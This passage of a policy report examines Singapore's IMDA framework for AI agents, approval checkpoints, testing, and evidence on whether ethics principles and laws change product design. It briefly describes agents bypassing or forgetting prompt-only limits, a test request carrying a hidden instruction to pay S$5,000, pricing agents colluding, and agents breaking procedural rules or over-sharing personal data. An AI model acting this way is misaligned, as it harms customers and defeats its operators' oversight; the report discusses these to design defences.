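The first level is human-in-the-loop, one of PDPC's three categories from 2020. The two middle levels don't fit those categories well, because a person is in the loop for some actions and over it for the rest. The fourth level is ambiguous because an observer is over the loop if they can stop the agent, but out of it if they only read the logs afterwards. A team that chooses this level should write down which it means.

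A designer can restrict an agent's autonomy while relaxing its action-space, or the reverse. A software agent that may search every file for the cause of a fault, but can't change any of them, has plenty of autonomy and a small action-space. Another agent with a larger action-space might be able to edit files and browse the web, but only with approval at each step. For the shop, the easiest safety measure is probably a smaller action-space. The refund agent doesn't need to delete accounts, so its designers can leave that tool out instead of relying on the agent to use it wisely.

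### Where the agent has to stop and ask

Under the second part, accountability, IMDA wants companies to define checkpoints at which a person must approve an action before the agent takes it. It suggests four kinds:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments
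- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- anything for which the user has asked to give approval, such as purchases above a certain price

Reversibility was one of several additional factors in PDPC's 2020 edition. For agents, IMDA makes it one of the main factors in the risk assessment and notes that a change can be hard to reverse because of its consequences, such as committing the company to a contract.

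A strict reading of the second item would require approval for every refund, since a payment is irreversible. But IMDA's own description of the third level of involvement allows payments below a set amount, so a team can let the agent take an irreversible action if little is at stake. The shop might settle on these rules:

| Action | What could go wrong | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read the customer's orders and delivery records | The agent opens the wrong record | Acts alone, on that customer's records only |
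| Refund S$50 or less | A small loss that the shop is unlikely to recover | Acts alone, up to S$100 per customer a month |
| Refund more than S$50 | A larger loss | Asks a person |
| Refund to a card that did not pay for the order | Fraud | Asks a person |
| Refuse a refund | A customer loses money they are owed | Acts alone, gives the reason and offers a review by a person |
| Delete an account | Permanent loss of data | No access to the tool |

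If 850 of the 1,000 requests are for S$50 or less and a review takes four minutes, staff spend 10 hours a day reviewing the other 150, compared with 67 hours for all of them. The monthly limit prevents a customer who discovers the threshold from claiming S$49 ten times. The shop also needs a daily ceiling on total small refunds, in case a fault makes the agent pay everybody.

The rule about refusals is the easiest for a team to forget. A refusal moves no money and deletes nothing, so it would pass most checkpoints unnoticed, yet it is the action most likely to hurt a customer. A company that bases its rules on how the agent could harm the company will tend to omit refusals.

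IMDA also advises that approval requests be short and make the risk clear, perhaps with a confidence score, rather than present the reviewer with pages of logs. For a complicated task, editing the agent's plan before it starts may work better than approving or rejecting the steps. For high-risk actions, the company can require a written reason for approving as well as for rejecting, so that agreeing with the agent is not the quicker option.

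Version 1.5 added checks on how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond. A reviewer who approves a S$900 refund in two seconds clearly hasn't opened the courier's record. The override rate alone is less informative, as in the aid office.

If no reviewer is available, IMDA suggests that the system deny the action by default. For a refund, this means the customer waits overnight. An agent that reorders medicine for a hospital ward would need a different fallback, because a delay there might do more harm than a mistaken order.

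### Limits in the software, not in the prompt

The third part of IMDA's framework, on technical controls, recommends building limits into an agent's tools rather than relying on written instructions, especially for high-risk actions. For example, instead of telling an agent never to refund more than S$50, a company can build the payment tool so that larger refunds fail without a person's approval. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant with loose default settings, IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" limits that exist only in a prompt. IMDA accepts that fixed rules don't suit every risk. Harmful content, for instance, takes too many forms to list, so a second model may be better at catching it.

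Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, applies this to its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues the agent a credential that lists the employee records it may use, the rules for expense claims and the maximum total it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent never sees salaries or bank account numbers, so an attacker can't trick it into revealing them. However, the limit on the total wouldn't stop a payroll in which two employees received each other's pay.

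IMDA also recommends that each agent have a unique identity tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. It further recommends that users not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Otherwise, a junior clerk could use an agent to read the directors' salaries.

### How Dayos and Tencent placed their checkpoints

Dayos, an automation company with its headquarters in Singapore, replaced its own IT helpdesk software with an agent. Before launch it scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores produced three tiers:

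| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Acts once the user confirms its proposal; a reviewer audits a selection biweekly |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems | Finds the likely cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, new software releases | Nothing |

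The third tier is an unusually clear design choice, since Dayos decided that some work was too risky for the agent even with an engineer watching. The first tier is more doubtful because Dayos treats all of that tier's actions as fully reversible. If an impostor obtains a password reset, the company can cancel the new password but can't undo the disclosure of files the impostor has already read. Asking the user to confirm doesn't prevent this, because the impostor would confirm. IMDA doesn't describe how Dayos checks who is asking, which matters more for this tier than the audits do.

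Tencent, the Chinese technology company, had to deal with approval fatigue in CodeBuddy, an agent that writes, tests and deploys software for its engineers. By default, CodeBuddy reads files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for that command or project. Users can loosen these settings for a prototype and tighten them for a project that contains passwords or customer data. When CodeBuddy proposes a complicated command, it explains the command and any side effects in plain language.

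Permanent permission saves an engineer from approving a command each time, but it means that one judgement covers every later use. Tencent addresses this with a monitor that requires fresh approval if a later command resembles a permitted one but looks suspicious, such as a command that used to fetch a web page and now also writes a file. The plain-language explanations are useful as long as they are right. If the same model writes both the command and the explanation, a misunderstanding could appear in both, and the engineer would approve something that the command does not do.

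### When several agents work together

Version 1.5 added a section on the risks of systems with more than one agent. In one of its examples, which could apply to the invented shop, a customer service agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while another agent, responsible for protecting revenue, blocks refunds above a certain amount. Each agent does its job correctly, but the customer doesn't get the promised refund. Testing the agents separately would not reveal this problem. The designers could prevent it by making the first agent wait for the second agent's decision before promising a refund, and by sending disagreements to a person.

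IMDA lists several other dangers. Agents may interpret the same request differently and work towards different goals. A company may create so many agents that it loses track of them. Agents may together behave in ways that nobody could have predicted from each one alone. Pricing agents at rival companies may watch each other's prices and settle on higher ones, although nobody told them to collude. Researchers have studied this with older pricing software and now with agents built on language models.

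IMDA recommends that agents exchange messages in a fixed format instead of free text, so that fewer stray instructions pass between them. It also recommends that companies limit shared memory, keep a central register of agents and test them together. These measures suit the shop's two conflicting agents, but they would do little about the pricing agents, because each company sees only its own agent and each price may look reasonable by itself. Shoppers would pay more, and checkpoints inside either company would probably not catch the problem.

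### Testing the route as well as the result

On 14 October 2026, IMDA launched the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability, which extends its January kit for chatbots and similar applications. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) lists the new kit's four steps: identify risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, then keep monitoring and retesting. Chee reports that testers check which tools an agent used, what information it accessed, what it decided along the way, whether it kept to its permissions, and whether the safeguards worked.

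A tester might invent 200 requests for the refund agent. Some would come from two customers with the same name, some from a customer who keeps claiming S$49, and one would contain a hidden instruction to pay S$5,000. The tester would then read the logs as well as the list of payments, because an agent could open six strangers' orders before finding the right one and still pay the correct amount.

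*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2026), a benchmark from the same month, suggests that such faults are common. It tested seven language models on 120 customer service tasks in areas such as banking, healthcare and government benefits, for a total of 840 runs. The models reached the right outcome in 69% of runs, but in 80% of those successful runs they broke at least one procedural rule, for instance by filing a customer's dispute with the bank without giving a notice that the customer was entitled to. Only 14% of all runs reached the right outcome and followed all the rules.

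These figures are a strong reason not to judge an agent by its results alone, but they don't measure how often agents break the law. One failed item was enough to fail a run, a language model judged some items, and the researchers wrote the rules themselves from American regulations.

In CXBench's default mode, the agent can only prepare a draft, which separate software submits after the customer has confirmed the details. IMDA recommends this kind of built-in limit, and the shop could use it for large refunds. The limit guarantees that the customer confirms before anything is submitted, but it can't make the agent give the notice. A team therefore needs a separate control or test for each rule it cares about.

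Logs can also be used to find out why an agent went wrong. In a trial that Google ran with Singapore government agencies, an agent that helped people apply for social assistance included unnecessary personal details in a significant number of cases. Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes considered the details relevant, or assumed it had to pass on everything it knew. The applicant would have received a complete form and might never have noticed the extra details.

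To develop the kit, IMDA consulted government agencies, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and more than 20 companies that deploy or test agents, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Chee mentions no consumer groups. On the same day, IMDA named the first five testing firms to be accredited.

### Does the framework still protect well-being?

IMDA lists five kinds of harm that agents can cause: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches, and disruption to connected systems. PDPC's 2020 principle made protecting human interests, "including their well-being and safety", the primary consideration. Neither "well-being" nor "human-centric" appears in version 1.5.

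The missing words matter because the five harms only partly replace them. IMDA's examples do include a wrong medical appointment that affects a patient's health, and bias in hiring and in awarding grants. But the list describes ways an agent can malfunction or exceed its authority, and an agent can also make people worse off while working exactly as intended. For example, a gym chain might tell its agent to keep members from cancelling, and the agent might ask one more friendly question each time until they give up. The agent makes no mistake, stays within its authority, treats every member alike, leaks nothing and disrupts nothing. Under the 2020 principle, someone at the gym chain should at least have asked whether this was good for the members.

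IMDA's treatment of skills shows the same shift. Version 1.5 says more about the danger that staff lose basic skills when agents take over entry-level work, and recommends training to preserve them. Losing these skills affects people's working lives, but IMDA's stated reason is business continuity, since a company may have nobody who can do the work by hand when the agents fail.

On balance, IMDA's guidance has narrowed to safety, security and accountability. The agent framework builds on the 2020 edition rather than replacing it, so a company that follows both still has the older principle. New guidance also has to concentrate on what is new, in this case an agent's ability to act. But a team building an agent will probably work from the agent framework, and nothing in its list of harms would lead the team back to paragraph 2.7(b).

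AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, similarly told Parliament in November 2026 that confidence in agents depends on who the agent is, what it may do and who is accountable for it. "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us," Lau said. The gym chain could easily answer all three questions.

### Does end-user responsibility put the burden on the wrong people?

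In the fourth part of the framework, IMDA divides the people who use agents into two groups. Customers and others who deal with a company's agent should learn that it is an agent, what it can do, how it uses their data and whom to contact if it goes wrong. Employees who work with agents should also get training, for example in how agents typically fail. Both groups have responsibilities too. For example, a company might ask users in the first group "to double-check all information provided by the agent".

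One objection is that a framework meant to protect people should not leave them to protect themselves. The shop's customer can't check whether a refusal is correct, because the courier's record and the refund policy are on the shop's computers. A notice telling customers to check everything would mainly help the shop, which could cite it in a dispute.

Users can set limits for an agent that reflect facts only they know. A S$300 purchase is trivial for one household but would cover most of a month's food for another, and no developer can tell which household is using the agent. An engineer at Tencent knows whether a project contains live passwords. IMDA presents user-set limits as an addition to the company's own and says that companies remain accountable for what their agents do.

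This reply works well for people who direct an agent and can change its settings, provided that the default settings are cautious, since many users will never open the menu. It works less well for employees whose managers give them forty approvals an hour and only a training video to prepare them. It hardly applies to the shop's customers, who know their own circumstances but have no control over the agent. The shop can reasonably ask them to describe the problem honestly, but checking the agent's work should remain the shop's job.

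An agent can also affect people who never use it. The person whom the booking agent removed from the gym's waitlist had no settings to adjust or notice to read, and may not have known that an agent was involved. Only the developers of the agent and of the booking system could have prevented the removal.

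## Do human-centric principles change design decisions?

Human-centric principles probably do change design decisions sometimes, but the evidence is thin. Developers know more about the ethical problems of AI than they did in 2019, and more companies have procedures for dealing with them. But few studies trace a particular product feature back to a principle, and the company examples in Singapore's Model Framework don't either.

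### What would count as evidence?

A principle has changed a design if the team would have decided differently without it. Suppose a company with a medicine chatbot adopts the principle "protect users' safety", and two months later its engineers make the chatbot ask for the patient's age before it gives a dose. The principle may have prompted them. But the pharmacist on the team might have insisted on the question anyway, the company's insurer might have demanded it, or the engineers might have read about a child harmed by a rival's chatbot. The product is the same in every case, and the company can truthfully say that it follows the principle.

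A feature that fits a principle is therefore weak evidence that the principle had any influence. Better evidence rules out more of the other explanations. From weakest to strongest, the main kinds are:

1. **A company's own account.** This can establish that a feature exists. But the company chooses what to tell, wants to look good, and seldom mentions what it would have built otherwise.
2. **Interviews and surveys.** Researchers can promise anonymity, so people admit more. However, people often don't know what influenced them, and those who agree to talk about ethics probably care about it more than their colleagues do.
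3. **Dated records and direct observation.** Minutes and old specifications can show that a team planned one thing, discussed a principle and then built another.
4. **Comparisons between companies or over time.** If adopters changed their products and similar companies did not, the principle becomes a likelier cause. The adopters may still have been more careful to begin with.
5. **Controlled experiments.** Researchers decide at random who receives the principle, so a difference too large for chance must come from the principle.

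This ranking compares kinds of evidence only by how well they identify a cause. Most experiments use invented decisions without deadlines or managers, so good meeting minutes can be more informative about a real product.

### Three companies in Singapore's framework

PDPC included company examples in the 2020 edition to show how "real-world companies have implemented certain practices". Three of these examples include a specific design choice.

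MSD's IT chatbot hands over to a person after three failed attempts, which a tester could check in a few minutes. But MSD chose that number through ordinary usability research. A company that wants its staff to use the chatbot has reason enough to do this, even without government principles on human-centric AI.

pymetrics has job applicants play games that measure things like attention and recall, then compares the results with a profile of the client's best employees. Before it deploys a model, it applies the American four-fifths rule. In PDPC's example, with equal numbers of men and women applying, 50 successful men call for at least 40 successful women. If the model selects only 39, the ratio is 39/50, or 78%, and pymetrics has to adjust the model before anyone can use it. It tests the model again on real applicants after deployment.

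This is the strictest of the three examples, since a single applicant can determine whether a model is ready, and it has the most obvious cause outside the framework. pymetrics says that legal requirements inform its fairness standards, and it cites the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as the source of the rule. It would very likely have used the same threshold if Singapore had published nothing. pymetrics also checks other demographic groups where they are relevant in a particular country. A principle could have prompted those checks, but PDPC doesn't say why pymetrics does them.

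The chief data officer and chief privacy officer sit on Mastercard's council for high-risk AI projects, where they check that a project's purpose is ethical and that the team has done enough to reduce possible harms. The council can withhold approval, which makes it more promising than a statement of values, but PDPC does not report how often it has done so.

Suppose the council reviewed 40 projects in a year. If it changed 12 of them and stopped 3, it influenced design, though its members may have been thinking of lawsuits rather than people's interests. If it approved all 40 unchanged, the review might be a formality, or the teams might have fixed every problem beforehand because they knew the council would look. Only the teams' earlier drafts would show which explanation is right.

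PDPC also doesn't say when pymetrics or Mastercard adopted their procedures. If either did so before January 2019, when PDPC published the first edition, the framework can't have been the reason. The foreword to the second edition describes a companion volume of cases in which companies have "implemented or aligned" their practices with the framework, and a company can be aligned without having changed anything. Grab, for instance, could easily have arrived at its reasons for automating trip allocation without the framework.

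PDPC published these examples to give other companies ideas, and they serve that purpose well. A hiring firm that had never heard of the four-fifths rule could copy it from the framework. The framework would then have influenced that firm, but the evidence would be in the firm's own records, not in pymetrics' account.

### What 161 studies found

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. "Responsible AI" is the industry's name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and related concerns. It covers much of what governments call human-centric but is broader than any national framework, so the review is mostly indirect evidence about such frameworks.

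The reviewers looked for peer-reviewed work from 2018 to August 2025 in which researchers interviewed, surveyed or otherwise studied practitioners. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found no new papers. They read all the papers without help from AI and grouped the findings into themes.

Awareness has grown. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work until a researcher asked, and some believed their work raised no such issues. In later studies, most could explain why these things matter, even if somebody else was responsible for them. Many of these comparisons involve different people answering different questions. A study by Vaast partly avoids this problem by returning in 2023 to the same 26 practitioners who had given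 interviews in 2020. They thought their field had begun to take AI ethics more seriously.

Companies have also made the work more routine. Developers in early studies discovered bias "by happenstance" or after a public complaint, and some were told to respond to public calamities instead of looking for harm. Since 2023, researchers have found in-house procedures for fairness testing, specialised jobs such as responsible-AI engineer, and mandatory compliance checklists. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards performance targets. Practitioners had once barely heard of free software for measuring fairness, but they now use it and adapt it to their own products.

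One study in the review comes close to linking human-centric guidance to design decisions. It concerns the People + AI Guidebook, Google's manual for designing AI products around their users. Practitioners said the guidebook had alerted them to risks to customers that they had overlooked. But the guidebook comes from a company and gives practical instructions, so its success is weak evidence that a one-sentence principle from a government would have a similar effect.

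The most relevant finding on government principles is that the Australian government's AI Ethics Principles shaped local practitioners' awareness, according to a 2024 study by Pant and others that Deng and colleagues review. Other Australian studies found the same for specific topics such as fairness and accountability. The review also reports that practitioners in continental Europe often traced their awareness to data protection law, and those in the United States and Britain to company policies and public debate.

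So a government's principles can reach the people who build AI. But Deng and colleagues define awareness as recognising that an issue exists and matters to the organisation. This doesn't include the skill to deal with the issue or the willingness to put it ahead of a launch date, so an Australian engineer could know all the principles and still build the same product.

### What stops awareness from reaching the product

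More than 120 of the 161 papers describe people who lack the training for responsible-AI work, including some whose job it is. Some developers, for example, removed sex from their data and assumed this fixed the bias. Others ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the results they liked to argue that the model was fair. Data scientists trusted charts they couldn't interpret and explained away suspicious behaviour in their models. A team that makes such mistakes may sincerely report that it has followed a principle of fairness, and an interviewer who doesn't inspect the model will probably believe it.

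Generative AI has made fairness harder to assess. A loan model either approves or rejects an applicant, so a team can compare approval rates across groups. But a chatbot can produce almost any text, and practitioners told researchers that they struggle to define a fair answer or identify whom an unfair one would affect.

Lack of support from employers is just as common a complaint, also appearing in more than 120 papers. Responsible-AI teams are short of staff, especially designers and policy specialists, and have to fit their checks into product teams' schedules. Some had time only for a superficial bias test. Leaders often resist requests for money or a later launch. Some practitioners respond by moving to better-funded work, and some of those who stay burn out. Startups generally have the least room for responsible-AI work because they are trying to survive.

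In over 100 papers, practitioners or researchers complain that the available guidance and tools are too general. A 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe found that companies had trouble applying published guidelines because the guidelines did not correspond to stages of development. Most tools also measure the output of a finished model, so they are little help with earlier choices, such as which problem to solve and what data to collect. These problems probably affect well-being principles more than safety principles, since governments have issued far less practical guidance on well-being.

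The last obstacles involve people outside the company. Teams usually consult users after settling the main features, and often only indirectly, through customer support or user researchers. Medical experts are expensive and busy, and privacy rules limit what a company can show them. The workers who label training data rarely have a way to report that their instructions are biased. When a product combines parts from several companies, the app's maker may know little about the model inside it, and the model's maker may never see how people use the app.

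Late contact with the people affected may be the most serious obstacle for a human-centric principle. A team that first meets them when the product is nearly finished can still fix faults, but it is unlikely to reconsider what it is building. Developers also can't safely guess what those people would want. In a 2022 survey that Deng and colleagues cite, AI practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance, while the general public gave more weight to safety and privacy.

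### How far the review can be trusted

The review is much better evidence of what practitioners say than of what they do. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the papers with an average of 27 participants. Only three papers reported observing people as they worked, and only two reported controlled experiments. Companies that give researchers access may also be unusually proud of their procedures.

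Only nine papers included participants from Asia, so the review is of little use for Singapore or Japan. It gives two incompatible figures for American participants, about 80% of papers in one place and 38% in another. Most of the studies concern older predictive models. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed, though they describe companies' failings at length.

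The growth in awareness is believable because so many separate studies report it. The growth in roles, checklists and tools is believable too, but it is a change in how companies are organised. The two experiments among the 161 papers are not enough to show whether the companies' products have changed.

### What developers do with a dilemma

In 2018, before the first national frameworks appeared, McNamara and colleagues tested whether the code of ethics of the ACM, an association of computing professionals, influences decisions. They presented 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with moral dilemmas from software development. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) quotes their conclusion that they "found no evidence that the ACM code of ethics influences ethical decision-making".

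This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that reading a good document will make people behave better. It doesn't prove that the effect is zero, since a study can miss a small one. It also doesn't show what would happen if a company built the code into its launch procedure, so that developers had to answer for ignoring it. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) points out that codes for developers are also limited because the business decides some of the biggest ethical questions, such as whether to build a tool at all.

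More recent interviews suggest that many practitioners don't think in terms of principles. Roberts and Zarrin (2025), in *From Values to Frameworks*, gave 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents three invented scenarios in which values such as fairness and privacy conflicted with performance. Most participants rarely mentioned the values. Many argued from the law, company policy or business practice, although the researchers had written the scenarios to require no legal knowledge.

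One software engineer held the user responsible: "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?" A product manager disagreed: "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong." A third group talked mainly about safeguards, such as having a person make the final decision. A human-centric framework would often recommend these safeguards, but the group treated them as good design. Their answers often matched responsible-AI policy, so they may have adopted a principle through policy without thinking of it as ethics. A researcher who counted only explicit references to values would miss this influence.

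Most participants reasoned in much the same way from one scenario to the next. If that holds beyond 11 people, a company could change its decisions more by changing who takes part in them than by rewriting its principles.

In *Making the Right Thing*, Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025) looked at the earlier question of which product to build. They asked 15 professionals, in four teams, to assess six ideas for AI products as if they worked for an education company. Each person answered 15 questions about an idea's value, cost and feasibility, with questions about harm mixed in. The team then placed the idea on a chart of risk and benefit.

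All four teams rated the same two ideas worst. One system would rate teachers using classroom video, test scores and student evaluations, and the other would watch students' faces and posture during exams for signs of cheating. The participants decided that the first system's risk to teachers outweighed the possible profit, although teachers would neither buy the system nor use it. Singapore's principle would support the same decision because it refers to "human beings" and not only customers. The researchers had not advertised the study as being about ethics, so they probably didn't attract only people with a special interest in ethics.

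However, all the teams in the study worked with the questions about harm, so it can't show that those questions made a difference. The teams also doubted both ideas on business grounds. They expected the teacher system to cost more to run than it was worth and the exam system to be expensive and unreliable. A harmful but very profitable idea would have been a harder test.

Most participants also said that they have no part in choosing new products in their real jobs. Those who do said that board members or investors often override the final choice in favour of something more ambitious and riskier. A principle that everyone in the workshop accepts won't change the product if someone outside the workshop makes the decision.

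### When a concern does become a feature

Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, link ethical concerns to design more clearly. They interviewed 14 people who develop or govern AI systems for combating human trafficking. One team was building a tool to screen workers for signs of exploitation. Frontline staff favoured using photographs to tell apart workers with similar names, but the team weighed this benefit against the danger to the workers and left the photographs out.

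This is close to the evidence the question requires, because we know what the alternative was, who supported it and why the team refused. Another interviewee's organisation made a chatbot for people who may be victims of exploitation. The designers assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder, so the chatbot has no accounts, does not collect IP addresses, resets after two hours of inactivity, and has a quick-exit button.

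Both teams seem to have started from what they knew about their users' lives, not from a published principle. Both tools were also meant to protect their users, and the researcher on the screening tool credited the "luxury of time" at a research institute. A commercial team six weeks from launch might have made the same judgement about the photographs and collected them anyway.

The interviews also show how concerns get lost:

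- **Nobody notices them.** An investigator who searches public data for signs of trafficking had nothing to add when the interviewer asked about racial profiling.
- **Something else outweighs them.** A specialist in supply-chain software said that "we still need to drive revenue first".
- **People lack the means to act.** A researcher wanted to spend time with the future users of a tool for detecting forced labour, but the fellowship provided no money, contacts or mandate for it.
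- **People pass them on.** A developer argued that ethics is a matter for whoever applies the technology.
- **The result doesn't last.** Some tools came to an end when the staff who ran them left.

A better-written principle might help with the first of these problems, and perhaps the second. It would not help with a lack of money, and if it didn't name who is responsible, it could make it easier to pass the problem on.

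Two smaller studies also found the weakness in everyday work. For *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven practitioners and surveyed 51. They concluded that companies don't do enough to apply ethical guidelines in their daily engineering. In the doctoral dissertation *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) reports that many of nine practitioners described limited enforcement of ethical standards. Both samples are too small to show how common the problem is.

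### Are principles useless, or even a cover?

Some critics think that principles have no effect, and others think they do harm. The second group uses the term "ethics washing" for the practice of adopting ethical commitments without changing a company's priorities or products. These critics argue that the commitments reassure customers and regulators, who then stop asking for anything stronger.

Some evidence supports this. Deng and colleagues cite studies of companies that adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations, or followed ethical practices only where these suited the business. They also draw a parallel with American anti-discrimination law, where Lauren Edelman's research showed that procedures for complying with the law could lose their connection to how employers treated people. Courts can accept such procedures as evidence that a company took care, even if nothing else has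 changed. Companies like the imaginary lender with the midnight loan offers could use Singapore's framework in a similar way, because PDPC tells companies that adopting it will help them demonstrate accountable practices.

Whether principles do harm depends on what a government would have done without them. They did damage if they replaced a strict law it would otherwise have passed, but if it would have done nothing, they did little harm and may have helped somebody. The criticism that principles are harmful is also hard to reconcile with the criticism that they are useless. If a document can lead a regulator to be less strict, it has some influence, and an engineer may be able to use it to persuade a manager.

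One of the two main arguments that principles do change design decisions is that they give staff authority to object. Someone has to answer an engineer who says a feature breaks a policy the board signed, whereas an engineer who just dislikes the feature can be overruled. In an example from Do-Ngoc and Carmel, a researcher at an international organisation withholds data about trafficking victims from law enforcement, and can do so because the researcher's unit has a protection mandate. Deng and colleagues similarly report that formal company policies give practitioners clearer authority to work on fairness, and that practitioners also cite customers' demands and the law when they ask for resources.

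But a mandate from an employer is much stronger than a voluntary text from a ministry. The review's many accounts of launch dates taking priority over ethical work suggest that having grounds to object is often not enough. Employees also need some protection from the consequences of objecting, which a national principle doesn't provide.

The other argument is that principles shape later rules, and the documents offer evidence of this. The European expert group asked for human oversight in 2019, and the AI Act later made it a legal requirement for high-risk systems. Legislators also copied the Commission's formula about AI as a tool for people into a recital. In Singapore, many measures from the Model Framework reappeared as checks in AI Verify. Legislators might have required human oversight anyway, but the shared wording makes some influence hard to deny. Such influence takes years and works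 through other people's decisions, so a researcher who interviewed developers in 2020 would have missed it.

Calling human-centric principles useless is too strong, but their direct influence on products remains mostly unproven. To check whether a principle constrains a particular company or only makes it look responsible, someone can ask whether a person with authority has ever delayed, altered or cancelled a product because of it, and ask to see the record.

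### A study that could settle it

A government could test its own principles before it publishes them. Suppose it offers free technical advice to 560 companies that are each about to build an AI product for deciding applications, such as loans or rentals. It assigns them at random to four groups of 140:

| | No one can delay the launch | A named employee can delay the launch |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice only** | Group A | Group B |
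| **Advice and the principle, with its guidance** | Group C | Group D |

Every company files its planned design before it learns which group it is in. A year later, testers who don't know the groups try the products. They check, for example, whether a rejected applicant can get a person to review the decision and whether that reviewer can change it, and they don't accept a policy document as proof. They also count the products that companies abandoned, because the most important effect may be a decision not to build something.

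If C (the principle alone) does better than A (neither the principle nor the authority to delay), the principle has an effect by itself. If B (the authority alone) and D (both) do better than A but equally well, the improvement comes from the authority and the principle adds nothing. If only D does better than A, the principle needs someone with the power to enforce it.

Suppose each group has 140 companies, and 20% of the products in group A offer a proper review, compared with 35% in group C (28 products against 49). The study would have about an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the true figures were 20% and 25%, it would need about 1,100 companies in each group for the same chance. A small effect would be very hard to detect, but it could still matter to many thousands of applicants.

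Recruiting even 560 companies would be ambitious. Singapore's pilot for testing generative AI had 17 organisations, and just over 60 companies gave feedback on its framework for agents. Companies that volunteer may also be more conscientious than the rest. In Singapore, the comparison groups could already have read the Model Framework, which has been public since 2019, so the study would work better if it tested new guidance. Guidance on well-being for AI agents would be a good candidate, since IMDA hasn't written any.

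In a cheaper version, researchers would give 280 professional designers the brief for the housing support software, have half of them read the principle first, and count how many in each half include an appeal. This would improve on the 2018 experiment because participants would produce a design instead of answering a question about ethics. But the result would probably overstate the principle's effect at work, because designers without a budget to keep to can add an appeal at no cost.

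Companies could provide some of the missing evidence without running experiments. Mastercard, for example, could publish how many projects its council has reviewed, how many the council changed or refused, and the reasons it gave at the time.

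## Do binding rules change designs more than voluntary principles?

Binding rules probably do change designs more than voluntary principles, but mainly where someone checks the product and can act on a failure. Data protection law seems to have changed both what developers worry about and which apps people can download. New York City's law on hiring software is just as binding, yet few employers have published the audits it requires. The EU's rules for high-risk AI don't apply until December 2027, so nobody can measure their effect on finished products yet.

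### Where a principle gets its force

A principle can gain force through a statute, a sector supervisor, a public buyer, a certificate or a company's reputation.

| Source of force | Who checks | What happens on failure | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute, such as the EU's AI Act | The provider, then national authorities; for some systems an independent body | Fines or removal from the market | Whether a product may exist; oversight, logs and accuracy in high-risk systems |
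| Sector supervision, such as Singapore's for banks | The regulator that licenses the firm | Closer scrutiny of the whole firm | Limits, approval steps and choice of suppliers |
| Public purchasing, as in Australia | The agency that buys the system | The supplier loses the contract | Anything the agency puts in the contract |
| Certification | A tester, usually one the company pays | No certificate | Faults that the test covers |
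| Reputation | Customers, journalists and staff | Lost sales | Features that customers notice |

The imaginary lender with the midnight loan offers shows how uneven the coverage is. The AI Act treats software that evaluates creditworthiness as high-risk, but those rules probably don't apply to the lender's software, which only picks the hour of the offer. One of the Act's bans might apply if the lender was exploiting people in financial trouble. A financial supervisor could ask the lender to justify the practice. Public purchasing requirements don't affect a company that sells nothing to the government, and a certificate would help only if the tester looked at repayments. The practice won't damage the lender's reputation as long as borrowers blame themselves for falling behind.

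Public purchasing can influence design very directly where it applies. Australian agencies, for example, have to test human control of the systems they buy. But each agency judges its own purchase, and officials who have already spent the budget on a system may not look hard for faults.

### The EU: large fines, late rules

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Legislators postponed them that July, and the amended text from Osborne Clarke gives these dates:

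- **2 December 2027** for sensitive uses, such as hiring, monitoring exams, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts, toys and medical devices

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, which covers how a provider organises its work to manage quality, in October 2026. The others, including the one on human oversight, are still in development.

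Companies don't have to follow these standards, but the European Commission calls them "decisive for legal certainty", because they help companies understand what to do and authorities know what to check. Without a standard, the provider of the hypothetical aid software has to guess how much oversight counts as effective. It could build a screen that stays blank until the official has entered an amount, then find that the standard requires something else. Waiting for the standard is cheaper, but it leaves families without the protection legislators promised them for another 16 months.

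The people who write the standards also settle questions that legislators left open. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has called for more openness in this work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Some critics think the postponement addresses the wrong problem. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, describes the amendments as "more cosmetic than real", arguing that the Act still requires too much of high-risk systems and that legislators only delayed the requirements. This is a little harsh, because the amendments also let the Commission reduce duties for certain products whose own safety laws protect people equally well. But a bank's scoring software gets no such relief, so the criticism holds for most of the uses in this report, where the same duties apply but start later.

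Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider has to show that the system meets the requirements and register it in a public EU database. Providers of hiring and credit software assess their own compliance, so the first outsider to check the system may be an official investigating a complaint.

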